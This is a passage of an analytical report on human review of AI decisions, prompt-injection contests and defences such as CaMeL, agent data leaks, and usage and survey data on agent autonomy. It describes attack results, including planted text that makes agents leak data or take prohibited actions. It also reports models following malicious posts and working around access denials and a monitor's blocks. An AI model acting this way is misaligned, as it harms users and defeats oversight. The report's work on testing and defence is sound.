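The experiments suggest roughly when reviewers introduce more errors than they correct. Suppose a system gets 50 of 1,000 cases wrong, and reviewers catch 45% of its errors, about the rate of the very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's experiment. They would correct about 23 cases, so review would increase the number of errors if they also wrongly changed more than 23 of the 950 correct decisions, or about 2.4%.

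If the system gets only ten cases wrong, the same reviewers correct four or five, and they add more errors than they fix once they overturn more than about 0.5% of the correct decisions. An operator may accept some extra errors if the ones reviewers prevent are worse. A missed cancer, for example, usually does more harm than an unnecessary second scan.

An organisation may keep human approval even when it adds no accuracy, because it gives patients, customers and courts an identifiable person to hold responsible. Sánchez points out that a doctor could face a claim either for following wrong advice or for rejecting correct advice. If approval survives for this reason, autonomous decisions will stay confined to managed settings as forecast, but this will count against the view that complexity, security and privacy keep them there.

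Organisations can also drop human approval where a trial supports it. Sánchez describes an autonomous system that screens people with diabetes for an eye disease. In a trial of 900 people, it detected 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without the disease, with no specialist checking its results at the time. These results met the targets set in advance with the American regulator. The decision is consequential, but the system makes it for only one disease and from one kind of image.

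### Better ways to review

Other kinds of human review may still be useful, even though one kind had poor results. MASAI, the largest trial in Sánchez's review, randomly assigned more than 105,000 Swedish women to have their mammograms read either by two radiologists, as is standard, or with AI support. The AI marked suspicious areas and gave each scan a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. With AI, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, and their reading workload fell by 44%.

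Screening with AI detected more cancers, and the rate of cancers appearing between screenings did not increase. It was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The trial covered one national programme and one AI system, and it did not measure deaths from breast cancer. Because a radiologist still read every scan, the trial supports shifting human attention towards the riskiest cases, but not removing it from the others.

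Sánchez suggests that AI helped more in breast screening than with the difficult written cases because a radiologist can quickly check a marked spot. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but other evidence is consistent with it. In an experiment cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people labelled data with AI help and were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort. Software that makes rejecting a suggestion as easy as accepting it would be an inexpensive improvement.

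Reviewers can also form their own opinion before they see the AI's. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of over 40,000 diagnoses of written cases. Groups that pooled human and AI diagnoses were more accurate than people or AI alone, because people and AI tend to make different mistakes. A doctor who starts from the AI's answer may repeat its mistakes and lose that advantage. But pooling saves no labour, because a person must still diagnose every case. A hospital would probably reserve it for difficult or dangerous cases.

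People who review cases one by one can't see some failures. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. Researchers then checked it against 38,455 hospital stays and found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. A doctor who sees one alert at a time can't easily work out these rates, but a hospital can do so by regularly comparing the model's predictions with what happened to all its patients, whether or not a doctor approves each decision.

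## Experiments on attacks and leaks of personal data

Researchers measure an agent's security by having people or programs attack it. Past records are less useful here than for measuring how often a model errs on hospital patients, because attackers change their messages until one works. The measured rate of successful attacks therefore depends partly on how much effort goes into the attacks.

### The competition of 2025

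*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes a month-long contest in spring 2025 in which almost 2,000 people tried to make AI agents break their rules. The contest took place on the website of Gray Swan AI, a company that tests the security of AI systems, and offered $171,800 in prizes. The agents ran on 22 leading models from eight companies. Each of the 44 scenarios gave an agent simulated tools and a rule to follow. For example, a medical assistant must not show one patient another patient's records. AI judges first decided whether an attack had worked, and contestants could appeal to human experts at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

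The contestants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000, or roughly one in 29, succeeded. The attacks made every model carry out every type of forbidden behaviour more than once. The table gives the share of sessions in which an attack succeeded. These rates are higher than one in 29 because a session could include several attempts.

| What the attacker achieved | By talking to the agent | By planting text for the agent to read |
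|---|---|---|
| A leak of confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Prohibited content, such as a scam | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| A prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| A goal that overrode the agent's rules | 7.0% | no figure |
| All types | 5.7% | 27.1% |

Attacks using planted text succeeded almost five times as often as attacks through conversation, and almost nine times as often when the goal was a prohibited action. Contestants chose where to spend their effort, so this is not a controlled comparison. Still, it suggests that an agent is much safer if it takes instructions only from a company's own staff and reads only what they write than if it opens mail from strangers.

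The organisers then selected 4,700 of the best attacks and replayed them against 19 models, two of which had not been in the contest. A single attempt produced between 20% and 60% of the forbidden behaviours, depending on the model. With ten attempts, most models came close to 100%. One message, with only the harmful request changed each time, worked for 58% of the behaviours on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

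Attacks that work on the more robust models usually work on the weaker ones too, and models from the same company tended to share weaknesses. An attacker can therefore develop an attack on one product and use it against another. A company that uses a second model from the same supplier to check the first may get less protection than it expects.

Zou and colleagues found little sign that more capable models were safer. GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o and scored higher on general tests, but it wasn't proportionally more resistant to attack. Giving models more time to reason didn't reliably help either. At that point security looked like a lasting obstacle to unattended agents, because companies were improving almost everything else about their models.

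### Why defences look better when they are new

Developers of AI defences can overestimate how secure a defence is by testing it against attacks that predate it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) examines attackers who can study a defence and adapt to it. Their stronger attacks got past published defences against prompt injection and against jailbreaks, in which a user persuades a model to give help it should refuse.

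Defences can still be useful despite this result, because one that makes an attack slower or more expensive will put some attackers off. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) gives an idea of how many, using data from a ten-day hacking contest with 217 active players and 11 challenges. About 98% of the players solved the introductory task, but only about 34% solved the final one, which had several layers of defence. Players succeeded slightly less often at extracting protected data (about 75%) than at manipulating what the model wrote (about 83%).

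The layered defenses therefore stopped two-thirds of the players, but more than 70 still got through. Stopping that share would be a great success against casual mischief, but it would not make a bank's customers much safer from theft.

Human contestants may no longer be the hardest test. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that the company trained to attack other models, partly because its latest models had scored almost perfectly on the usual tests. GPT-Red learns by playing against models learning to defend themselves. It succeeded in 84% of attack scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers, according to InternetUA's *OpenAI створила ШІ-хакера для пошуку вразливостей* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. In one trial, it got an agent running a vending machine to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50 and cancel another customer's order.

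OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from its commercial products so that nobody can use it for real attacks. Criminals could still build a similar program, which could keep trying after a person would give up. Success rates from human contests may therefore understate what a well-equipped attacker can do.

### Newer models are harder to attack

Developers now publish attack rates in system cards, the test reports that accompany a model's release. The table lists some of these rates alongside the results from 2025. The tests differ too much for a ranking, but rows that share a test are roughly comparable.

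| Model | Test | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 models, mostly from early 2025 | Attacks from the 2025 contest, 44 scenarios | 20–60% | close to 100% for most models after 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Coding, no added safeguards | 0% | 0% after 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Working through a graphical screen, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same, with safeguards | no figure | 57.1% after 200 |
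| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Attacks from the 2025 contest, 19 scenarios | 0.1% | near zero after 100 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026 | Gray Swan's attacks from early 2026 | no figure | 27.0% after 15 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | The same | no figure | 8.5% after 15 |

The figures for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, come from the technology news site VentureBeat. The model was perfectly secure in a constrained coding environment but very insecure when it worked through a graphical screen, where an agent can come across almost anything. So it makes little sense to ask whether a model is safe from prompt injection without specifying its task.

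Repeated attempts succeeded less often than the formula for independent attempts predicts. At 17.8% per attempt, the chance of at least one success would be 86% after ten independent attempts, and success would be practically certain after 200. The actual figure after 200 was 78.6%, presumably because attacks succeeded almost at once in some scenarios and kept failing in others however often the attacker tried. Added safeguards prevented only about a quarter of the eventual successes.

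Two months later Anthropic reported a large improvement. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives a single-attempt success rate for attacks of 0.1%, compared with about 18% for Opus 4.6 on the same test. But the test reused attacks from the 2025 contest, and developers had had a year to train their models against attacks like these.

The improvement OpenAI reports depends heavily on the choice of attacks. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the share of planted-text attacks the model resisted in the company's internal test rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, which means the failure rate fell 18-fold, from 3.77% to 0.21%. On 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan, covering coding, computer use and other tools, the improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol was only about threefold.

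One likely reason for the gap is that OpenAI used GPT-Red both to train Astra and to test it, which would make Astra especially good at resisting GPT-Red's attacks. The threefold figure is probably a better guide to what a new attacker would find. Even that figure may be too favorable to Astra, because Gray Swan collected the attacks in contests held before Astra's release, so they were not tailored to its weaknesses.

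The risk an operator faces from an 8.5% attack success rate depends on how the failures are spread across scenarios. If the agent nearly always failed in 8.5% of scenarios and never failed in the rest, an operator who identified the bad scenarios could keep the agent out of them and let it work alone elsewhere. If every scenario carried the same 8.5% risk over 15 independent attempts, no scenario would be safe, and the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be about 45%. The results for Opus 4.6 look more like the uneven pattern, which is encouraging for anyone hoping to solve the problem by choosing carefully where the agent operates.

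Anthropic's latest progress looks less dramatic. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test it includes, but also reports that the new model was more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious instructions. Google says that specialist teams imitate attackers to keep finding new attacks on Workspace, its office software, and that it develops new defences against them. This continuing search suggests that Google does not expect to solve the problem soon.

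Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra are thus three to 180 times harder to attack than earlier models from the same companies, depending on the test. This weakens the forecast if it means that autonomous AI decisions will be confined to managed settings permanently. Zou and colleagues had good reason to say in 2025 that robustness was lagging behind capability, but companies have since trained models directly for robustness, and it has improved.

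### CaMeL, a defence that doesn't rely on the model's judgement

Better training makes a model less likely to follow a stranger's instructions. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, limits what can happen when a model follows them. It builds on Willison's design, in which one model plans and another reads.

Suppose Ann asks her assistant to send the budget to the address in Bob's latest email. The planning model turns her request into a short program that finds the email, extracts the address and sends the budget there. Ordinary software, called the interpreter, runs the program and operates the tools. A stranger who forged Bob's email can't add a step to the program, because the email goes only to the reading model.

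The stranger can still supply a false address, and using two separate models would not by itself stop the budget from being sent there. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains how CaMeL prevents this. The interpreter labels data by source and permitted readers, much as in Kolluri and colleagues' design, and a written policy allows or denies each tool call. If the policy allows budgets to be sent only to colleagues, it denies the call that would send the budget to the false address.

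For any action that CaMeL's policy covers, it hardly matters how often attacks fool the model. Even if every attack fooled the reading model, it could not send the budget to a stranger. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that an operator can also add CaMeL to a model it cannot retrain. An ordinary sandbox gives weaker protection against leaks, because one that permits outgoing email will also permit a plausible email that contains secrets.

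Checks of this kind stop agents from completing some tasks, partly because some plans depend on what the agent reads. In the studies that Kolluri and colleagues discuss, the loss was up to 30% of AgentDojo tasks.

CaMeL also does not prevent several kinds of harm. If a forged email contains false sales figures and Ann asks for a summary, she will get a false summary, because no tool call breaks a rule. The design trusts the user's request, so it offers less protection when the user is the attacker, as in the first column of the contest table. That is the normal situation for an agent that serves the public. Somebody also has to write the policies, and a careless rule that lets budgets go to "anyone in the address book" will let them go to any supplier listed there.

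The programming language is also a weakness. The planner writes its programs in a restricted form of Python, whose flexibility makes it hard to verify in advance where data will go. *Operationalizing CaMeL* compares the language unfavourably with those that can check the flow of information before a program runs.

*CaMeLoT* proposes a successor that addresses the problem with temporal logic, a notation for rules about the order in which things must happen. One rule might be that the agent never emails a customer file after opening a message from outside the company. Software can check the whole plan against such rules before any of it runs. It can also check liveness, which means that required events eventually happen, such as every customer who asks for a refund getting an answer. This is useful because the easiest way to make an agent secure is to have it refuse everything, and such an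 agent would fail the liveness check.

CaMeL supports a version of the forecast in which agents stay in managed settings but no person has to approve or watch each step. An agent that runs inside it is clearly in a managed setting, because it must write out a plan before it reads incoming mail, which employers don't require of a secretary.

### Leaks without an attacker

An agent can also disclose private information by mistake. For example, Ann's clinic and her employer may both ask her AI assistant why she will be away on Thursday. The clinic needs to know her diagnosis, but telling her employer would be a serious leak, so the assistant has to work out what belongs in each reply.

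OpenAI tested this kind of judgement in simulated workplaces with email, messaging, sales and project-management software. The instructions were ambiguous, the permissions were complicated and many files were similar, but every task could be completed safely. OpenAI ran each model once without special instructions and once with a confirmation policy that told it when to stop and ask the user, such as before certain messages or purchases. The table gives the rate of each bad outcome for two of the models.

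| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data sent where it should not go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message to an outsider | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Any bad outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |

Astra leaked data about a third as often as Sol when neither had the policy. Stopping to ask made a big difference to Sol's purchases, a smaller difference to its leaks, and no clear difference to Astra's leaks. A model can easily recognise that it is about to spend money, but it may not detect that the spreadsheet it is attaching has a second page of salaries. It then won't ask, and the user gets no chance to object.

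Confirmation also becomes harder to justify as agents improve. The policy prevented about one bad outcome in every nine tasks with Sol, but only one in 250 with Astra. If it produced one question per task, Astra's user would answer 250 questions to avoid one bad outcome, and by then would probably be approving them without reading. OpenAI made the tasks difficult on purpose, so the policy would presumably prevent even fewer bad outcomes per task in ordinary office work.

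The alternative is to restrict what the agent can read. An assistant that has never seen Ann's diagnosis can't disclose it, but it also can't rearrange her week around her treatment. A long memory makes the choice harder, because the assistant could disclose in October anything it remembers from March. A reasonable compromise might be to let it remember a great deal but limit which memories it can use when it writes to outsiders. CaMeL's labels could enforce that limit, as long as someone had recorded who may read what.

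In another of OpenAI's tests, an agent with a browsing task found a simulated message board where posts, apparently from other agents, urged it to disclose private information or approve improper access. Sol followed the posts' instructions in 52% of trials and Astra in none. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke bad behaviour, so the 52% figure doesn't estimate how often Sol would do this in ordinary use. The comparison between the models is more informative, and it agrees with the attack results that Astra, the newer model, performs much better.

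### From test rates to real losses

Tests measure how often an attack succeeds once launched. An operator also needs to know how many attacks to expect and how much harm each success would do. Contests are a poor guide to how many attacks to expect. Contestants got immediate feedback, attacked simulated tools and risked nothing, while a real attacker may face a blocked account or prison. But a real attacker could also steal more than the whole prize fund from one badly protected company.

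If a shop's refund agent receives 1,000 hostile messages a month, about two will succeed at Astra's internal failure rate of 0.21%. An agent that can refund up to £5,000 could lose the shop around £10,000 a month. With a cap of £50, the shop would lose around £100. The cap reduces the loss as much as making the model a hundred times harder to fool would, and it takes an afternoon to program. It probably also reduces the number of attacks, since few people will go to much trouble for £50.

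Employees fall for fraudulent emails too, and these experiments mostly compare models with other models, so an agent could be easier to fool than the average clerk or, by now, harder. Even if they were equally easy to fool, the shop would have reason to give the agent a lower cap, because a trick that works on one copy of an agent will probably work on all of them, and the contest showed that it may also work on a competitor's agent.

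The spending cap has to be in the payment software, because the model may not follow a request to stay within it. OpenAI tested how its models react to a barrier such as a message denying access. Sol looked for another way to finish the task in 64% of trials and Astra in 19%. These were mostly low-stakes situations without the outside safeguards that might have stopped the models. When a second model had reviewed and blocked a command, Sol still tried to get round the refusal 5% of the time, while Astra never did.

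The experiments support particular limits on agents far better than they support confinement in general. The case for limits is strongest when an agent reads strangers' text, holds private data and can send messages or money, the combination that Willison and Meta warn against. Removing one of the three protects against attacks better than asking a person to approve each step. If an agent reads only trusted material, such as when it reconciles a company's own accounts, prompt injection is little reason to limit it more tightly than a human accountant. Liebhold's security argument therefore applies much better to personal assistants and customer service than to back-office work.

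Companies don't seem to be waiting for attack rates to reach zero before offering broader agents. Less than four weeks after publishing Astra's system card, OpenAI added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. OpenAI describes dots as "built to handle everything", though owners can still deny them access to their inboxes.

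## Usage records and surveys of companies

Buyers of an OpenAI agent decide how much it does alone, even if it is meant to handle everything. Usage records are the best evidence of what they decide, because the records don't depend on what people remember or will admit. But they cover only a few products, so surveys are the only evidence for most industries.

### Anthropic's records

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses data from Claude Code, the company's programming agent, and from its public API, through which thousands of customers build Anthropic's models into their own software. The researchers could follow whole sessions in Claude Code. From the API, they sampled 998,481 tool calls, which are single actions such as running a command or sending a message, but they couldn't link the calls into sessions. To protect privacy, they had Claude classify the data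 instead of reading it themselves.

A turn in Claude Code lasts from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn took about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. The longest turns, those in the top 0.1%, grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. They became somewhat shorter after mid-January. Anthropic suspects that a rush of new users and a return from holiday projects to office work contributed to the decline.

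Users can also switch on full auto-approval, which lets the agent act without asking. People with fewer than 50 sessions did this in roughly 20% of sessions, and people with about 750 sessions did it in over 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving every step, which leaves little need to interrupt, to monitoring the agent and stepping in when it goes wrong.

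Experience may not be the only reason people with more sessions use auto-approval more. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so users had to average about five sessions a day to reach 750 before the study came out. People who used the agent that often may have trusted it more from the start.

Users mostly interrupted the agent to steer it. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). None of the five reasons Anthropic lists is that the agent was about to do something dangerous. Claude also stopped on its own to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it stopped to ask questions more often than people interrupted it.

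### What the million tool calls leave open

On the public API, 80% of tool calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of calls, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer. At face value, these figures fit Liebhold's forecast well.

The 73% is probably too high. When Anthropic's staff checked a sample, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none. The figure could also miss some human involvement, because a customer's employees may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see them.

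More seriously, the forecast depends on how these figures overlap. About 8,000 actions in the sample (0.8%) were irreversible. Since 27% of all calls had no apparent human involvement, people might have been involved in all 8,000 or none. Irreversibility is also a poor measure of how consequential an action is. For example, a bank can reverse a loan refusal a month later, but the applicant may have lost the house by then.

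Anthropic also had Claude score the risk and autonomy of each call from 1 to 10, then averaged the scores for similar actions. Fetching patients' medical records scored 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy. Trading cryptocurrency for profit scored 7.7 for autonomy but only 2.2 for risk, though Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades were real. Few kinds of action scored high on both scales, and many of the riskiest were probably security tests.

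People had some part in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. The review model would predict this decline if approval takes more effort as the number of steps grows. The decline would worry Liebhold, who expected complexity to keep people in charge, although a mistake in a complex task doesn't necessarily hurt anybody.

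All of this data comes from one provider. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, and no other field made up more than a few percent. Sampling by tool call also gives extra weight to agents that take many small steps, as programming agents do. Programmers can run code to test it and can undo a bad change, so they have less reason than most people to supervise every action. Anthropic says that trust may develop more slowly in law, medicine and finance, where checking an agent's work can take significant effort.

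### Whether models could handle more freedom

Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. If so, reliability isn't what currently limits agents' autonomy, which would count against the provisional reading of the forecast.

The longest turns grew steadily instead of jumping whenever a new model came out. Anthropic infers from this that better models were not the only cause, and suggests that users also came to trust the agent, gave it harder tasks and benefited from improvements to the product. That seems right, but it doesn't show whether the agent would have done well with even more freedom.

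Anthropic also cites METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% chance of success. The longest turns in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes at the time of the comparison. Anthropic concedes that the two numbers measure different things. The five hours are human working time, while the 42 minutes are how long the agent ran. An agent that did a five-hour job in 40 minutes would appear in Anthropic's records as a 40-minute turn, even though it was working at the limit of its estimated ability. Few managers would also accept a 50% success rate for unsupervised work.

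Among the company's own employees, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. People stepped in less as the agent got better, which fits the provisional reading at least as well as it fits an overhang.

Agents could plausibly handle more freedom than users give them, but Anthropic hasn't demonstrated this. A good test would give randomly chosen users' agents more freedom and count the errors. Ideally, someone other than Anthropic would run it, because the company earns more when customers hand over more work.

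In February, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. The default changed to auto mode, as Willison reported, on 14 August 2026, and a classifier now checks tool calls, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. The February rates of auto-approval therefore probably underestimate what individual users now allow. Large organisations on the Claude Enterprise plan still have to opt in, so that their administrators have time to review the change. They can use the same models as everyone else, so the remaining limit comes from their own procedures, not from the models' abilities.

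The earlier approval requests may have provided little protection. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. They may have done so because nearly all the requests were harmless or because they had stopped reading them, and the approval rate alone can't distinguish the two. Users still refused about one request in 14, and those could have been the harmful ones.

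### Developers differ more than their tasks do

Programmers have adopted agents quickly. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 31% of developers said they used them, and in a smaller follow-up in April 2026, 59% did. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports both figures, along with its own survey of 203 developers who already used agents, conducted in August and September 2026.

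Wu and colleagues asked about agents' autonomy in 11 activities, using a scale from 1 for close supervision to 5 for independent work. They had planned to use the five levels of autonomy that Feng and colleagues had proposed, but people in the pilot found them hard to interpret. For testing, 53% of developers rated their agents' autonomy at 4 or 5, compared with 39% for security and compliance and 34% for planning.

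Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in these ratings, while differences between activities explained only 2.1%. Knowing who developed an agent is therefore far more useful for predicting how much freedom it gets than knowing what kind of job it does. If the danger of the job set the limits, one would expect the activities to matter more.

That inference warrants some caution because 70.3% of the variation remained unexplained. Some of it may come from developers judging each job by its stakes, which a broad label like "testing" doesn't capture. One developer may watch an agent closely because the tests use hospital records, while another who is testing a video game leaves the agent alone.

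However, Wu and colleagues also looked at 65 developers who worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. These developers reported approving actions without close review more often than the others did for six of seven types of action. Across the whole sample, 64% often approved at least one type without close review. By type, the share was lowest for reading passwords and other sensitive files (21%) and highest for using the internet or outside services (36%), which can also expose an agent to prompt injection.

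Among developers who were aware of a security or privacy incident, or of a worrying practice, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who weren't aware of any. The difference persisted after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Learning about an incident probably doesn't make people careless, so some unmeasured habit or pressure at work is a likelier explanation. Still, this is poor support for the idea that security worries keep agents confined.

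Developers who were more concerned were more likely to follow some privacy practices, such as removing sensitive details before giving the agent a task, but were no more likely to use safeguards on what the agent could do. This is consistent with the theoretical argument that privacy limits what people show an agent more than it limits what the agent may decide.

Most developers did keep some limits. Of the 203 developers, 63% required approval or warnings before risky actions and 53% restricted the agent's access, but only 20% logged or audited its actions. The answers are self-reports from volunteers, whom Wu and colleagues recruited mainly through LinkedIn and Prolific, which pays people to take surveys. They discarded almost two-thirds of the 583 submissions, mostly because people had answered suspiciously fast.

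### Four surveys of companies

A programming agent's mistake usually harms nobody until it reaches a production system, the live software that customers depend on. When VentureBeat surveyed its readers in August 2026, 56% of respondents at organisations with autonomous agents said they already allowed certain production changes based on automated tests alone, or were building systems to allow this within a year. The figure had been 75% in July (Plumb, 2026, *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*).

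The 56% consists of 32% who already allowed such changes, for specific low-risk agents or changes, and 24% who were working towards allowing them. The fall from 75% could therefore reflect abandoned plans more than withdrawn permissions. Over the same month, the share who expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

This comparison may be unreliable because the two surveys questioned different, self-selected people. Of the 140 respondents in August, 16% had no autonomous agents, which leaves about 118. Even for a random sample of that size, the margin of error on the 56% would be about nine percentage points either way. The August survey also had more respondents with the final say on buying AI, but that doesn't explain the fall, because the figure fell from 88% to 61% among those people alone. The fall followed incidents in July in which agents had acted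 outside their limits, but VentureBeat's data doesn't establish that the incidents caused it.

Vanson Bourne, a market research firm, ran a much larger survey of 3,600 decision-makers at companies with annual revenue above $500 million, in seven industries and on several continents. Pogorelec (2026), reporting the results in *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, names no sponsor but quotes the chief executive of Avanade, a technology consultancy, on the findings. Vanson Bourne asked respondents whether the AI their teams used could act within defined rules without routine review, or could finish whole processes without human approval. The share who said yes ranged from 54% for tools that generate text or code to 59% for chatbots and virtual agents.

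The words "within defined rules" make this much weaker evidence against the forecast, because a system held to tight rules is in a managed setting. One of the five categories was robotic process automation, software that repeats fixed office routines such as copying figures between forms. A company can leave such software unattended without trusting an AI system to decide anything important.

The accounting and consulting firm EY asked more directly about important decisions when it surveyed 1,754 senior leaders in business and government with the research firm Oxford Economics. EY (2026) released the results on 3 December as its first *Trust in Agentic AI* survey. According to EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026), 41% said agents at their organisations had the power to make or approve material business decisions. Agents had permission to start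 financial transactions at 21% of organisations, and to sign and execute contracts at 19%.

These figures are the strongest evidence against Liebhold's position in any of the surveys, because payments and contracts are plainly consequential and can be hard to undo. But an agent that can initiate a payment may still need a person to release it, and one that signs contracts may be limited to standard forms for small sums. EY's figures also don't show whether the agents that made material decisions were supervised. About half of the organisations (52%) watched most or all of their agents in real time, and 65% said they could stop an agent or revoke its access immediately. Nearly all (99%) had seen at least one problem or near miss in the past year that needed intervention, though EY didn't ask how bad it was.

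HFS Research, working with the outsourcing company Genpact, surveyed 545 senior executives in 11 industries. Nearly 80% still ran agents in assisted or supervised modes, in which people kept the authority to approve key decisions.

### Why the headline figures disagree

EY (2026) also published a smaller American poll in September, under a headline about autonomous AI outpacing oversight. It surveyed 202 senior AI decision-makers at public companies with at least $1 billion in revenue, and EconoTimes reports that 91% of them used agents. Its main result is in the table with the others.

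| Survey | What counted as a yes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| EY, United States | Some systems work without real-time human involvement | 85% of companies with agents |
| Vanson Bourne | AI acts within defined rules without routine review, or finishes processes without approval | 54–59%, by type of AI |
| VentureBeat, August | Certain production changes go live without human review, or will within a year | 56% of organisations with autonomous agents |
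| EY and Oxford Economics | Agents make or approve material business decisions | 41% |
| HFS Research | Agents are not mainly in assisted or supervised modes | just over 20% |

A hypothetical retailer has 20 agents. Eighteen prepare work for employees to approve, one is a chatbot that answers customers' routine questions, and one refunds faulty goods by itself up to £5,000. The retailer's programmers review every change before it goes live. Its director would truthfully answer yes to EY's American poll because two agents work alone, and yes to Vanson Bourne because of the chatbot. The answer to EY and Oxford Economics would depend on whether £5,000 is material to the company. The director would answer no to VentureBeat and HFS Research. All five surveys could be accurate, and most of the gap between 85% and 20% could come from the difference between having at least one unsupervised agent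 and having mostly unsupervised agents.

The respondents may also be wrong about their own companies. Executives know the official policy but not always what employees do, and 31% of Vanson Bourne's respondents reported unapproved AI tools in use. A manager at a Canadian healthcare company admitted uploading business information to an AI app despite understanding the security risk. Such surveys probably miss some autonomous use of AI that nobody authorised.

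EY, Genpact and Avanade all advise companies on AI, so they benefit commercially from finding that adoption has outpaced controls. That may affect which numbers they headline, though it is no reason to think they invented them. The more cautious conclusion from all five sources is that many large companies now let some agents act without prior approval, usually within other limits, and that a minority let them commit money or sign contracts.

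### What consumers hand over

Consumers are a useful comparison with companies because no compliance department governs their choices. EY's *AI Sentiment Report* (2026) found that 16% of people across 23 countries and territories had used AI that acts on their behalf in the previous six months. According to CXM's *Consumers Are Already Letting AI Make Decisions for Them, EY Finds*, the survey sampled more than 18,000 people, and 84% had used AI of some kind.

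Among people in the same survey who had not used autonomous AI, 36% would let it apply discounts at the checkout, 34% resolve customer service issues, 30% manage home security and 21% schedule appointments, according to TechIntelPro's *84% used AI in past 6 months as autonomy becomes reality*. These preferences don't follow the stakes very closely. More people would let AI manage home security than schedule appointments, perhaps because alarm systems already work alone while scheduling involves personal preferences.

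In Georgia CEO's *EY Survey* (2026), 66% of respondents worried about AI systems being hacked, and the same share thought human oversight essential. EY called security the greatest concern but added that adoption was outpacing fear. It didn't report whether the people who worried about hacking were the ones avoiding autonomous AI, so the survey can't show whether security was holding consumers back.

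EY found that only 14% of respondents in Britain felt comfortable relying on fully autonomous AI, according to TechRadar's *'Trust is not keeping pace with technological capability'*. If people elsewhere feel the same, some of the 16% who have used such AI were presumably uncomfortable about it.

### Reasons for holding back

Security and privacy, two of Liebhold's three reasons, are prominent among the reasons companies give for not using agents more. In April 2025, EY surveyed 500 senior American business leaders, of whom 34% had begun to try agents and 14% had fully implemented them. The biggest barriers were trust and safety, according to Tech Brew's *Trust is the biggest obstacle to adopting AI agents, EY finds* (2025). CIO Dive lists cybersecurity, data privacy, a lack of regulation and gaps in company policy among the biggest barriers. Only 24% of the leaders put employee resistance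 in that group, according to EY (2025).

Reliability is more prominent in the 2026 surveys. In EY's survey with Oxford Economics, 55% of respondents put reliability or judgement among their top three barriers to deployment. Vanson Bourne's survey asked a different question, about the biggest barriers to becoming a leader in AI, and 36% named security, governance or regulation. Because the surveys offered different lists of answers to different people, they can't prove that companies have become less afraid of hackers and more aware of ordinary mistakes since 2025, though that may have happened.

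In VentureBeat's survey, 61% of respondents whose organisations test agents and other AI features before release said that, in the past year, at least one had passed the tests and then caused a failure that reached customers. Such failures give an organisation good reason to doubt an agent's reliability and keep human review, even if it can explain every decision the agent makes.

Wu and colleagues asked developers to write in their own words what would make them willing to give agents more autonomy, and 175 gave usable answers. This was the most useful question because it was directly about autonomy.

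| What developers wanted | Share of answers | Closest of Liebhold's reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable work that fits the project | 66% | None |
| To see what the agent does and why | 35% | Complexity |
| Limits on access, security safeguards and protection of sensitive data | 34% | Security and privacy |
| A way to undo or contain mistakes | 19% | None |

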